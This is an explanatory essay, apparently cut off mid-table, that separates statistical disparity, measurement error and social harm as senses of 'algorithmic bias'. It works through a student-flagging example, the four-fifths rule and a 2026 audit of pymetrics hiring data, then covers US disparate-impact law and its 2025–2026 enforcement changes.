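# What "algorithmic bias" means and does not mean: statistical disparity, measurement error and social harm

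## What do people mean when they call an algorithm biased?

Algorithmic bias commonly means skewed or unfair results from computer systems, especially results that affect people differently by race, sex or other group. Abeba Birhane, who founded the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, defines it in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science as "prejudicial, discriminatory, unjust, inaccurate, or otherwise disparate performance or outcomes" along the lines of race, gender or some other attribute. A result can fit some of these adjectives and not others. A bathroom scale can be inaccurate without being unjust, and a hospital's cancer figures can differ sharply between men and women because the disease affects them differently.

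Birhane traces concern about algorithmic bias to well before machine learning. Joseph Weizenbaum, who developed one of Bank of America's first computer systems in the 1950s, argued that computerised banking let large institutions strengthen existing hierarchies. The phrase "algorithmic bias" reached the wider public after 2016, when reporters at ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, examined a tool for predicting which defendants would reoffend and concluded that it was biased against racial minorities. Studies of face analysis software and news of an Amazon hiring tool that penalised women soon followed.

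Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, complained that public discussion of algorithmic bias had mixed together so many types, sources and effects of bias that "the term has little coherent content". A speaker who calls an algorithm biased may mean any of three things, each of which can be true when the others are false: that its results differ between groups (a *disparity*), that the data behind it fail to record what its users want to know (*measurement error*), or that it makes people's lives worse (*social harm*).

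### A tool that flags people

Suppose a university with 1,000 first-year students wants to know early which of them will fail the year. *Algorithmic bias* (Fazelpour and Danks, 2021) uses a predictor of student success as its running example because universities all over the world build them. The staff start with the records of earlier students. Each record contains *features*, which are facts available at the start of the year, such as school grades, choice of courses and distance from campus. It also contains a *label*, the recorded outcome (failed or did not fail) that the model will have to predict. A learning algorithm searches the records for patterns that connect features with labels and uses them to produce a *model*. The model then uses a new student's features to calculate a *score*, such as 0.7, which the staff read as a 70% chance of failing.

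To use the scores, somebody has to choose a *threshold*, say 0.5, and the tool flags every student who scores at or above it. Suppose it flags 250. By the summer, 200 of the 1,000 students have failed, so the *base rate*, the share of a group that has the outcome, is 20%. The tool had flagged 150 of those 200. The 50 it missed are *false negatives*, and the 100 students it flagged who passed are *false positives*. A lower threshold would catch more of the students who fail but also flag more of those who pass. No threshold eliminates both kinds of mistake unless the scores perfectly separate the students who fail from those who pass.

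The students are divided into two groups of 500. The tool flags 90 students (18%) in group A and 160 (32%) in group B. In group A, 75 students (15%) fail, compared with 125 (25%) in group B. People who agree on these numbers can still disagree about whether the tool is biased, partly because they use the word "biased" to mean different things.

The word "algorithm" is ambiguous too. In *Fuck the Algorithm*, Stinson (2022) notes that the Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill before the US Congress in 2019, refers to algorithms in its title but to automated decision systems, such as police use of face recognition, in its text. The difference matters because nobody thinks "2+2=4" is biased, but a whole decision system, including its staff, obviously can be. Fazelpour and Danks observe that in practice the argument is nearly always about the model, which turns features into scores.

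### The statistical sense

In statistics, bias is the difference between an estimate's average value and the true value. A publication of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), contrasts this systematic distortion with random error, which may distort any one result but balances out over many. Stinson gives the example of a survey whose sign-up sheet hangs near the top of a bulletin board. Tall people sign up more often than short people, so the volunteers' average height overestimates the average for everyone. Repeating the survey or recruiting twice as many volunteers from the same board would not correct the error.

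Calling something biased in this sense is not a criticism. For example, a coin bent into a slightly concave shape will land more often with the concave side up, but there is nothing wrong with such a coin (Antony, 2022).

Statisticians sometimes choose biased estimates on purpose. Suppose that five students took an obscure course last year and two of them failed. The raw failure rate, 40%, is an unbiased estimate of the course's long-run rate, but with only five students it will vary a lot from year to year. A sensible analyst moves it towards the university-wide rate of 20% and reports perhaps 25%. That estimate is biased for any course whose long-run rate differs from the average, but it tends to be closer to the truth, because an estimate's average squared error equals its bias squared plus its variance (how much it varies). An estimate with a bias of 1 and a variance of 4 has an average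 squared error of 1 + 4 = 5, compared with 9 for an unbiased estimate with a variance of 9. Danks and London count this trade-off among the good reasons for deliberately building a statistical bias into an algorithm.

A statistician would call the student tool biased if its scores were too high or too low on average. If students with a score of 0.7 fail 60% of the time, year after year, the scores are too high. If 70% of them fail in both groups, and the other scores match actual failure rates equally well, a statistician can truthfully report no bias, even though the tool flags 18% of one group and 32% of the other.

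Such a report rarely satisfies the people who were worried about the gap. Twitter wrote in its comments to NIST that analysts had shown plenty of technical skill in arguing that criminal risk tools had no statistical bias, but that this had "done little to assuage the concerns" of the tools' opponents. Civil rights organisations feared that the tools would deepen racial disparities in criminal justice, and statistics about current arrest patterns did not address that fear. Schwartz and colleagues concede that the statistical view does not capture the full range of risks, and they also consider systemic and human bias.

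### Bias as unfair discrimination

The civil rights groups were using the word roughly as Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum had defined it in *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996). They called a computer system biased if it systematically and unfairly discriminates against some people in favour of others. In a passage that Stinson quotes, they say a system discriminates unfairly if it denies someone a good or an opportunity, or assigns someone an undesirable outcome, "on grounds that are unreasonable or inappropriate".

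Bias in this sense must be both systematic and unfair. Scores that always run five points too high are not biased unless they lead to something unfair. If a student loses a scholarship because a clerk mistyped an identity number, that is unjust, but a one-off error is not bias. The definition does not consider what the designers intended, but it does require a judgement, which no dataset contains, about which grounds for a decision are reasonable.

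Researchers still use this definition. Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026) adopt it in *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* and explicitly separate it from statistical bias, after noting that the literature often uses "fairness", "bias" and "discrimination" interchangeably. They point out that discrimination is a legal concept and that a statistical disparity does not necessarily amount to it. Under EU law, a disparity can support a presumption of discrimination, and the other side must then prove that it treated people equally. The everyday phrase "gender bias" also has a moral sense. According to *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), it covers not only statistical error but also the way an algorithm can amplify discrimination that women and LGBTIQ people already face, as with the algorithm at Austria's public employment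 service.

Friedman and Nissenbaum also sort biases by where they come from. *Preexisting* bias exists before the system, in society at large or in the people who build it. If lecturers have long marked group B more harshly, the labels will carry that harshness into the model. *Technical* bias comes from engineering constraints and choices. Stinson calls this category a hodge-podge. Its examples include screens too small to show every option, misused random number generators, and formulas that capture a vague concept badly. *Emergent* bias appears in use, typically some time after the design is finished, when the users differ from those the designers had in mind, for example when a system with written instructions is used by people who cannot read.

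Real cases do not always fit a single category. Street Bump was a smartphone app that detected bumps during car rides and reported them to a central system for allocating road repairs. People in wealthier neighbourhoods were much more likely to own smartphones, so the app failed in its aim of making the allocation fairer. Stinson finds a case for all three kinds of bias: phones were already scarcer in poor areas, the app relied on technology found only in certain phones, and the designers were wrong about who would use it. Stinson prefers to ask where in the system the bias is and, separately, who (if anyone) is responsible for it. People with good intentions can still gather a lopsided dataset or build an unsound model.

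### Raji's thread

Computer scientist Deborah Raji discussed the conflict between these senses of "bias" in a Twitter thread in 2021. The debate was already heated because Yann LeCun of Facebook and Timnit Gebru of Google had quarrelled on Twitter the year before over whether bias comes only from data.

Data Smart Schools' blog post *Deb Raji on what ‘algorithmic bias’ is (… and what it is not)* paraphrases Raji's thread and quotes only its opening line, so it takes some care to separate Raji's points from the blogger's. The post credits Raji with the view that bias can come from more than the training data. Old records can reflect past injustice, but people also decide how to define the task, build the model and evaluate it, and each decision can add bias. Bias can also enter when people use the outputs, even if the model itself has no faults. The post cites Alex Albright's finding that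 judges in Kentucky overrode a recommendation to grant bail more often when the defendant was black than when the defendant was white.

Raji also gives a reason why colleagues bristle. Computer scientists learn "bias" as the name of a statistical defect that competent practitioners work to reduce, so they may hear a complaint about discrimination as a complaint about sloppy statistics.

The blogger then goes further and argues that because humans are subjective and societies are unequal, algorithmic bias can never be "fixed", and no tool built on data can be less flawed than the outlook of its makers and users. This seems to be the blogger's own inference, and it does not follow from the points about data, design and use. Showing that better data will not cure every bias does not show that no remedy will, and some particular biases are quite simple to fix.

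### Sorting by surname

Stinson describes how Toronto-area school boards assigned children to online classes in alphabetical order in 2020/2021. The boards were slow to hire enough teachers, so the classes at the end of the alphabet had none at first. Pupils whose surnames began with Z, the overwhelming majority of them Chinese-Canadian, had to wait an extra two weeks for school to start. The first letter of a surname was acting as a *proxy* (a measurable quantity that stands in for another) for race, though nobody had chosen it for that purpose. Stinson calculated from 2000 US census data that 6.8% of people who identified as Asian or Pacific Islander had surnames beginning with X, Y or Z, compared with 0.75% of white people.

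A lottery would have broken the link between surname and delay. (It would not have conjured up any teachers. Somebody's children would still have waited two weeks, just not so predictably.)

Stinson saw the same sorting while supervising an exam for a huge undergraduate mathematics course at a North American university. The last hall, alphabetically by surname, held about 80 students whose names began with Z, and all but one were Asian. Nobody was worse off, because this hall had decent lighting, extra paper and sturdy desks like the others.

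A disparity is a measured difference between groups, whatever its cause, and there was a very large one in the exam hall. Social harm is a setback to people's opportunities, resources, safety or standing that results from how others build or use a system. Only the Toronto pupils suffered it, because of a shortage of teachers, which is not part of the sorting rule. Neither case involves measurement error, the gap between what one wants to know and what the data record, because the boards recorded every surname correctly.

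Measurement error can also hide a difference between groups. Suppose that at the imaginary university, struggling students in group B tend to withdraw before the exams, while those in group A sit the exams and fail, and the registrar does not count a withdrawal as a failure. The labels then understate how many students in group B are struggling. A model built on them could easily flag 18% of both groups, and anyone who checked only the flag rates would see no problem. Fazelpour and Danks describe a related case, in which a university measures student need with surveys that staff hand out at one spot on campus, such as the counselling service, and so learns little about students who never go there.

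Whether any of this harms students depends on what the university does with the flags. Fazelpour and Danks point out that the same code can disadvantage minority students when the university uses it to decide on enrolment or financial aid, and benefit them when it is used to decide who gets support. With the original 18% and 32%, group B would lose the most scholarships if the university denied them to flagged students, and gain the most tutoring if it offered them tutoring instead. Harm can also occur without a disparity, since a university that withdrew funding from flagged students in equal proportions across the groups could leave everybody worse off.

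One practical reason to keep the claims apart is that they require different evidence. An auditor can establish a disparity from the list of flags and the students' group membership, perhaps in an afternoon. Finding measurement error takes an independent check, such as interviews with the students who withdrew, because the list contains only what the registrar recorded. To establish social harm, someone has to learn what happened to people after the flag and estimate what would have happened without it, which is usually the hardest part.

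### Bias as asymmetry

Some philosophers think the senses of "bias" have a common core. Danks and London define it very broadly, as deviation from a standard, so the same thing can be biased by one standard and unbiased by another. In the US figures they cite, women make up 7.8% of aerospace engineers and 97% of speech and language pathologists. In both professions, the share of women deviates from that in the population at large. Whether either profession deviates from a *moral* standard depends on the standard and on how people come to enter the profession or stay out of it.

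Waters and Honenberger (2025) object in *AI biases as asymmetries* that defining bias as deviation from a standard is too broad. Every crime deviates from a legal standard, and an athlete who fails a tryout deviates from a performance standard, but neither is an example of bias. Drawing on the philosopher Thomas Kelly's book *Bias: A Philosophical Study*, they define bias as "violation of a contextually relevant symmetry standard". A symmetry can be thought of as a swap that should make no difference. For example, swapping heads and tails on a fair coin doesn't change the odds, and changing an applicant's race but not their qualifications shouldn't change the decision.

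The account is attractive because it covers bent coins, skewed estimates and racist hiring with one definition, without implying that they are equally bad, and because it allows for asymmetries that nobody should want to remove. One of Waters and Honenberger's examples is a prostate cancer model with a higher false positive rate for men than for women, which they recommend leaving alone. They argue that when an asymmetry is unacceptable, it is almost always because it misrepresents something, distributes something unfairly or departs from sound reasoning, as when nurses trust a diagnostic machine more than the evidence warrants. Another advantage of the account is that it includes this kind of faulty reasoning, which doesn't clearly fit under disparity, measurement error or social harm.

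The definition is hard to apply because it does not specify which symmetries are "contextually relevant", and any tool that sorts people must break some symmetry. A tool that flags 18% of group A and 32% of group B is biased if swapping the groups should leave the flag rate unchanged, but not if the relevant swap is between two students from different groups with identical records, and the tool scores them alike. Which swap is relevant is what people were arguing about in the first place.

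*Bias*, a critical review of Kelly's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, has a good test case. A basketball referee penalises the attacker whenever a defender moves sideways into the attacker's path, although the rules make this the defender's foul. The referee makes the mistake equally often for both teams. The reviewer considers this referee incompetent but not biased, which is a problem for Kelly's more general claim that bias is systematic departure from a norm. Defining bias as asymmetric treatment seems to fit the case better, since swapping the teams changes nothing. But the referee clearly treats attackers and defenders asymmetrically, and an attacker could fairly complain of bias towards defenders.

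Philosophers also disagree about whether "bias" has a neutral sense. In *Comments on Kelly*, Berker (2025) argues against positing one. Kelly, replying in *In defense of bias* (2025), resists the suggestion that every non-evaluative use of the word is a misuse. The example of a biased coin seems to favour Kelly, since people call coins biased and are understood. Still, most listeners will hear "the algorithm is biased" as an accusation, so anyone who means it neutrally needs to say so.

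Some critics find the vocabulary far too neutral. Birhane summarises their argument that "algorithmic bias" is an abstract, palatable name for what may be plain racism or misogyny, and that it makes the damage look like an accidental side effect. Defining bias as asymmetry is more abstract still. The Toronto school boards and the exam hall had the same asymmetry between surnames early and late in the alphabet, so this definition needs a separate judgement of fairness to tell the two cases apart. Friedman and Nissenbaum's definition includes that judgement, so people who disagree about what is unfair will also disagree about what is biased.

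## What does a gap between groups show?

American employment lawyers have been measuring disparities for decades, and auditors of hiring software have borrowed their arithmetic. A group's *selection rate* is the share of its applicants who get through a stage of hiring:

$$s_g = \frac{\text{applicants selected from group } g}{\text{all applicants from group } g}$$

The *impact ratio* divides that rate by the rate of the most selected group:

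$$r_g = \frac{s_g}{s_{max}}$$

If an employer interviews 60 of 100 male applicants and 42 of 100 female applicants, the impact ratio for women is 0.42/0.60 = 0.7. Under the *four-fifths rule*, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of *adverse impact*, the legal term for a disparity in selection large enough to deserve a closer look. The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978.

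The ratio ignores how many people applied. If 6 of 10 men and 4 of 10 women get interviews, the ratio is 0.67, but two different decisions would have closed the gap. Analysts therefore add a test of *statistical significance*, which estimates how easily luck could have produced a gap of that size:

$$z = \frac{s_{max} - s_g}{\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n_{max}} + \frac{p(1-p)}{n_g}}}$$

Here $n_g$ and $n_{max}$ are the numbers of applicants in the two groups, and $p$ is the selection rate of both groups combined. The denominator is the typical size of the gap that luck would produce if both groups had the same chance of selection. In that case z would be above 1.96 or below −1.96 about one time in twenty, so analysts usually treat 1.96 as the cut-off. If 6 of 10 applicants are selected from one group and 4 of 10 from the other, the ratio of the rates is 0.67 and z is only 0.9. With 600 and 400 out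 of 1,000, the ratio is the same but z is 8.9. When the groups are very large, z can pass the cut-off even if the gap is small. If 100,000 people apply from each group and the rates are 50% and 49%, z is 4.5, although the ratio is 0.98 and few people would care about the difference.

The impact ratio also depends on which outcome counts as being selected. The imaginary university's tool flagged 18% of group A and 32% of group B. If flagged students get tutoring, the flagged students are the ones selected, and group A's ratio is 18/32 = 0.56, which fails the four-fifths rule. If flagged students lose a scholarship, the students who aren't flagged are the ones selected. The selection rates are then 82% for group A and 68% for group B, and group B's ratio is 68/82 = 0.83, which passes. The flags are the same in both cases, and z is 5.1 in both.

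### Four million applications

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, applied both tests to the records of pymetrics, which sold screening algorithms to employers. The records cover 4,197,168 applications that 3,372,132 people submitted for 1,746 positions at 156 employers from December 2018 to December 2022.

Applicants played 12 or 16 online games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed, trust and planning ability. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees in the role from that of random people in its database. The model scored each applicant between 0 and 1, and anyone above 0.5 was rated "recommend". Bommasani and colleagues count "do not recommend" as a rejection because the average position attracted 2,404 applications, more than a recruiter would read.

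| Group | Selection rate, all positions pooled | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact | Share of the group's applications sent to those positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
| Hispanic/Latino | 56.8% | 748 | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% |

With all positions pooled, the impact ratio for Black applicants is 52.5/58.3 = 0.90, which passes. Researchers from pymetrics had published a similar passing result in 2023, also from pooled data. Bommasani and colleagues call this use of pooled data an improper, or at best incomplete, reading of the federal guidance, which was meant to catch discrimination by a single employer. They tested each position separately and found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.6% of them.

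That 10.6% is a share of the 772 positions, out of 1,746, where at least 30 applicants had reported their race. Of the 772, 136 (17.6%) had a ratio below 0.8 and a z beyond 1.96. Hundreds of tests will produce some "significant" results by luck, so the researchers applied a standard correction that limits the expected share of false alarms among the positive results to 5%, which left 82 positions. They add that the uncorrected count may matter just as much in practice, since an enforcement agency can choose which employers to investigate.

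Of the Black applicants in the data, 30.7% applied to at least one of the 82 positions. If Black applicants to these positions had been recommended at the same rate as the most selected group, another 11,513 applications would have gone forward. The equivalent figure for Asian applicants is 29,320. The gaps appeared even though the games contain no names or other overt signs of race and pymetrics says it tries to remove adverse impact from every model it builds.

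### How pooling hides a gap

Suppose an employer has two jobs, and 100 people from each group apply for each.

| | Group A selected | Group B selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 80 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.625 |
| Job 2 | 50 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 0.625 |
| Both jobs pooled | 130 of 200 | 130 of 200 | 1 |

Each job fails the four-fifths rule by a wide margin (z = 4.4 in both), although the pooled figures are equal. Equal pooled figures do not help the people in group B who wanted job 1.

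*AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, the researchers' own summary for Stanford HAI, gives a similar illustration of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. The pymetrics data look less dramatic. Only 4 positions showed adverse impact against white applicants, so combining positions seems to have hidden the large gaps more by averaging them with small gaps in many other positions than by offsetting them with large gaps in the opposite direction. Combining positions within each occupational group still hid most of the problem. Architecture and engineering was the only group whose combined ratio fell below 0.8, at 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants.

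Pooling applicants across jobs can also create a gap that doesn't exist within any single job. Suppose an employer selects 80% of applicants from each group for job 1 and 20% from each group for job 2. In group A, 80 people apply for job 1 and 20 for job 2, while in group B the numbers are reversed. The employer selects 68 of the 100 applicants from group A and 32 of the 100 from group B, a ratio of 0.47, although it treated the groups identically in both jobs. An auditor who sees only the pooled figures can't tell this employer from one that marks group B down in every job.

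New York City has written pooling into its rules. Local Law 144 of 2021 requires employers that use automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit, which reports impact ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity. A vendor may give the auditor historical data from several employers. As Bommasani and colleagues read the city's worked example, the auditor then merges all of it, regardless of position or employer. Under this method, the employer in the table would publish a ratio of 1, and pymetrics would publish 0.90 for Black applicants. The law sets no minimum ratio, so its force comes mostly from publication. A more basic weakness is that employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers them, which earlier research found limits its effect.

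### The limits of the hiring study

About 60% of the applicants did not report their race. Bommasani and colleagues expect that this made them underestimate the problem, because it left many positions untested and many affected people uncounted. They are probably right about the number of people, but the measured selection rates could be too high or too low if people who disclose their race tend to play the games differently from people who don't.

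The study also applies an American legal standard to a worldwide set of applicants. Only 16% said they lived in the United States (more than half gave no country), and the most common city was London. Some of the 82 positions may therefore not be covered by American law.

Most importantly, the researchers had no data on how good the applicants were, whether the games predict performance at work, or whom the employers eventually hired. A position with an impact ratio of 0.7 could therefore have a test that predicts performance very well or one that doesn't predict it at all.

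The summary for Stanford HAI is bolder than the paper. It puts the share of Black applicants who applied to positions with adverse impact at 26%, which in the paper is the share of *applications*. It also describes the tools as increasing racial bias. To know that, one would have to know how the same employers would have treated the same applicants without the tools, and the study has no such comparison. (It does compare pymetrics with a large experiment using invented résumés, but mainly to ask whether the same people get rejected everywhere.)

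### What could produce a gap

Suppose a test for a single job passes 60% of group A and 40% of group B, with enough applicants that the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The impact ratio is 0.67. The gap could have several quite different explanations.

The groups may have different base rates. In hiring, this means that a larger share of one group's applicants would do the job well. If the job requires fluent Portuguese and more of group A's applicants speak it, an accurate test will pass more of them. At the imaginary university, more of group B failed the year, so a tool that predicted failure well would probably flag more of them. This explanation doesn't settle whether injustice caused the difference in base rates, or what anyone should do about it.

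The difference may also come from who applied. Suppose an employer hires 10 of 20 applicants from group B and 50 of 100 from group A, which gives an impact ratio of 1. The next year it advertises widely among group B, attracts 100 applicants, many of them with little chance of being hired, and hires 30. The number of people it hires from group B has tripled, but the group's selection rate has dropped from 50% to 30%. If group A's rate is still 50%, the impact ratio has fallen to 0.6. The employer would have had a better ratio if it had not advertised more widely.

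A third possibility is that the test rewards a proxy, like the surnames the Toronto school boards used to sort pupils. The pymetrics models were trained to identify people who played like a client's current staff. If most of those staff came from one group, any habit of play common in that group could earn points, whether or not it was relevant to the work. This could happen without anyone putting race into the model or noticing its influence.

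The test may also measure the same ability less accurately in one group. For example, a game meant to record processing speed might run slowly on cheap phones. If group B's applicants more often own cheap phones, the game will make them look slower than they are, and part of the gap will come from their phones.

These explanations can all be true at once, each accounting for a few points of the gap. Selection rates alone can't show how much each one contributes. That requires other evidence, such as how people with high and low scores later performed, and US law determines who has to find it.

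### What US law does with a gap

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employers from discriminating by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The courts recognise two kinds of claim. In *disparate treatment*, an employer intentionally treats people worse because of their group, for instance by throwing away applications from women. In *disparate impact*, an employer uses a rule that looks neutral but disadvantages one group more than others, and cannot justify the rule by the needs of the job. A worker claiming disparate impact does not have to prove that anyone meant to discriminate.

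The Supreme Court established the second kind, disparate impact, in 1971, in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* Duke Power required a high school diploma or a pass on a general intelligence test for certain jobs. Both requirements disproportionately excluded Black workers, and neither was significantly related to doing the jobs well. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court held that Title VII also covers practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation". Congress added disparate impact to the statute in 1991.

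A case proceeds in three steps. First, the worker has to identify a particular practice and show that it *causes* a disparity. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), workers at an Alaskan salmon cannery pointed out that nonwhite workers held most of the cannery jobs and white workers held most of the others. The Court ruled that this was not enough, because an imbalance in a workforce can have a "myriad of innocent causes".

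In the second step, the employer has to prove that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The Uniform Guidelines describe three ways to do this, called *validation*. An employer can show that scores correlate with performance at work, that the test is a fair sample of the work (a typing test for a typist), or that it measures a trait that matters for the job. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win in a third step by showing that the employer refused to adopt an alternative that would serve its needs equally well with a smaller disparity.

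A ratio below 0.8 is a reason to investigate. The pymetrics study roughly completes the first step for those of its 82 positions that American law covers. The second step depends on whether the games predict performance and the third on whether a better model was available, and Bommasani and colleagues say they know neither. They write in their summary that the system "discriminated" against applicants, but their evidence does not establish this, at least in the legal sense of the word.

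### Enforcement in late 2026

Federal agencies have largely stopped asking those questions. On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which aims to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". According to *Trump's Executive Order*, from the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, the order told agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority and pushed them to ask courts to lift existing settlements based on that theory. A president can't repeal a statute by executive order, but can decide what the government's lawyers work on.

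The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) is the agency that matters most for hiring. By November 2025 it had ordered its staff to close every pending charge that alleged only disparate impact, according to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *EEOC Issues Directive To Close All Pending Charges Alleging Only Disparate Impact* (2025). Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) points out that the order makes it difficult to investigate technology that discriminates unintentionally. The commission's previous enforcement plan had promised to focus on AI in recruitment, but the plan it adopted in June 2026 concentrates on intentional discrimination and names corporate diversity programmes as targets. Colosimo's *EEOC Revises National Enforcement Plan* counts the new plan among the biggest shifts in federal enforcement in decades.

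Five days after the new plan, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded that the EEOC's approach to disparate impact was unconstitutional. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) keeps the claim only as a way of detecting likely intentional discrimination. On this reading, an employer need only show that a practice is a reasonable way of serving a valid business purpose, and aptitude tests are presumed to be job-related.

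The EEOC has been dismantling its older rules since then. In October it voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on screening applicants for criminal records, as Colvin reported in *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance* (2026). In December came a 2-1 vote to stop collecting figures on the race and sex of companies' workers, which the commission had used for six decades to look for signs of discrimination, according to Hsu (2026), in *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race*. (Those reports covered employees, not applicants, so they could not have revealed the gaps in the pymetrics data.)

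The EEOC also plans to rescind the Uniform Guidelines themselves. Its agenda projected a final rescission in November 2026, effective January 2027, according to Ogletree Deakins, an employment law firm. The commission has sent the proposal to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, but does not seem to have published a final rule by early December.

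None of this has changed Title VII. Workers can still sue, state agencies can still enforce their own laws, and courts don't have to follow the Office of Legal Counsel. Ogletree Deakins warns that the rescission may even leave employers worse off, because they would still have to prove business necessity if a worker sued but would no longer have an officially approved method of proving it. Bloomberg Government reported in *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) that some employers are now unsure whether to test for adverse impact at all.

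Federal agencies have retreated further from disparate impact outside employment. Title VI of the same Act covers programmes that receive federal money, and Congress never wrote disparate impact into it. The Justice Department removed disparate impact from its Title VI regulations in December 2025, and the departments of the Interior, Transportation, Agriculture and Labor did the same between May and July 2026, as Ogletree Deakins recorded. The Education Department followed in July, so it will no longer treat a school policy as discriminatory merely because it hurts one group of students more, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026).

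### The dispute over disparate impact

The Office of Legal Counsel mainly objects to what the threat of a lawsuit makes employers do. Its leading example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). The fire department in New Haven, Connecticut, used an exam to decide whom to promote, and white firefighters did better on it than others. The city risked a disparate-impact suit if it kept the results, so it discarded them, denying people promotions because of the race of those who had passed. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, since the city had no strong evidence that it would have lost a disparate-impact suit.

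The Office argues that this bind is common, because nearly every job requirement has a disparate impact on some group. Proving that a requirement is necessary is also expensive. For a study correlating test scores with job performance, the Uniform Guidelines list 34 "essential" items of documentation. An employer may find it cheaper to adjust its hiring to remove the disparity, which amounts to a quota. On this view, the Constitution guarantees equal treatment, not equal results, so the government may not pressure employers into using racial quotas.

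The National Women's Law Center, in *The Office of Legal Counsel's Opinion on the "Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability"* (2026), replies that the law has never imposed liability based on statistics alone. An employer with a large gap between groups wins if its requirement predicts who will do the job well and nobody can point to an equally good alternative. The Center adds that removing a pointless requirement helps everyone it excluded. If an employer drops credit checks for a job that has nothing to do with credit, white men who once fell behind on a student loan also benefit.

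The Center is right about the three steps, but that doesn't fully answer the argument about incentives. An employer that would win at trial may still prefer to avoid one by quietly hiring by quota. How often employers do this is an empirical question, but the Office of Legal Counsel supports its answer with *Ricci*, judicial opinions and legal scholarship, and offers no figures. If few do, the doctrine's burden is mostly paperwork.

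Software changes the balance somewhat. Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, argues that Title VII sets the right test for any screening device, which is whether it measures what the job requires. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), she worries about systems that reject qualified people for reasons that nobody, including the employer, can adequately explain. A law against intentional discrimination is hard to apply to such a system, because a model trained to pick out people who play games the way 50 current employees do has no motive to uncover, and the manager who bought it may have had good motives.

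The Office's narrower reading would still cover practices with no plausible connection to the job. But games sold as a measure of planning ability sound plausibly connected, and would probably benefit from the presumption in favour of aptitude tests. The employer might then never have to show that the games predict anything, even though that is in doubt. A rejected applicant could still try to prove that an equally effective test with a smaller gap was available. The applicant would need data on how the vendor built its models and how well the people it recommended later performed. Even Bommasani and colleagues had neither, though they had data on four million applications.

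## When does the trouble lie in what is measured?

The makers of the pymetrics games had to assume that people who play like an employer's current staff will also work like them, and gameplay data alone cannot test that assumption.

In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) argue that many of the harms people blame on algorithms come from assumptions about how to measure things that cannot be observed directly. They borrow their vocabulary from the social sciences. A *construct* is an unobservable quantity such as ability, health need or risk of reoffending. *Operationalisation* means choosing something observable that developers believe is related to it. For example, a hospital may use its records of what each patient cost to estimate who needs care, and a court may use arrest records to predict who will commit another crime. The cost or the arrest becomes the label, and over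 time people tend to forget that it is a stand-in.

### Random and skewed error

Jacobs and Wallach begin with height, which is about as easy to measure as anything gets. They write the nth measurement of a person's height as

$$\hat{h}_n = h + \epsilon_n$$

where $h$ is the true height and $\epsilon_n$ is the error. With a decent ruler the errors are random and average out.

Men and women both exaggerate their heights on dating websites, but men do so more often and by larger amounts. If men added 3 cm on average and women 1 cm, the profiles would overstate the average height difference between the sexes by 2 cm. Measurement error that differs between groups in this way is *skewed*.

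A measure is *reliable* if repeated measurements of an unchanged thing agree, and *valid* if it captures what its users think it captures. Random error mainly threatens reliability, while systematic error threatens validity. *Neither Valid nor Reliable* (2025) applies the same distinction to language models that grade other models' answers. Jacobs and Wallach illustrate poor reliability with the case of Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with 26 years' experience. A model that rated teachers by changes in their pupils' test scores gave him 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next.

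They also describe Britain's Universal Credit system, which calculated a claimant's monthly income over one-month windows that began when the person applied. Although the system recorded every payment correctly, someone paid £1,000 on March 30 and another £1,000 on April 29 could have both salaries fall in one window, appear to earn £2,000 a month, and lose benefits. A claimant with the same job who had applied on another date might have no trouble.

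A reliable measure can still be invalid. An arrest record gives the same answer every time a clerk looks it up, whether or not it says much about crime. Jacobs and Wallach split validity into seven aspects:

| Aspect of validity | What to ask | A case where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the results look plausible? | A teacher's score jumps from 6 to 96 |
| Content | Does the measure cover the whole concept, and only that? | Health costs depend on access to care as well as on illness |
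| Convergent | Does it agree with other, well-tested measures? | A teacher with excellent reviews gets a low score |
| Discriminant | Does it pick up something it shouldn't? | Cost-based scores select few Black patients, although Black Americans are in worse health on average |
| Predictive | Does it predict related facts that were not used to build it? | Patients with equal predicted costs differ in health |
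| Hypothesis | Does it support what researchers expect of the concept? | Income, used as a measure of social status, puts healthy rich students near the bottom |
| Consequential | What happens when people use it? | Teachers teach to the test |

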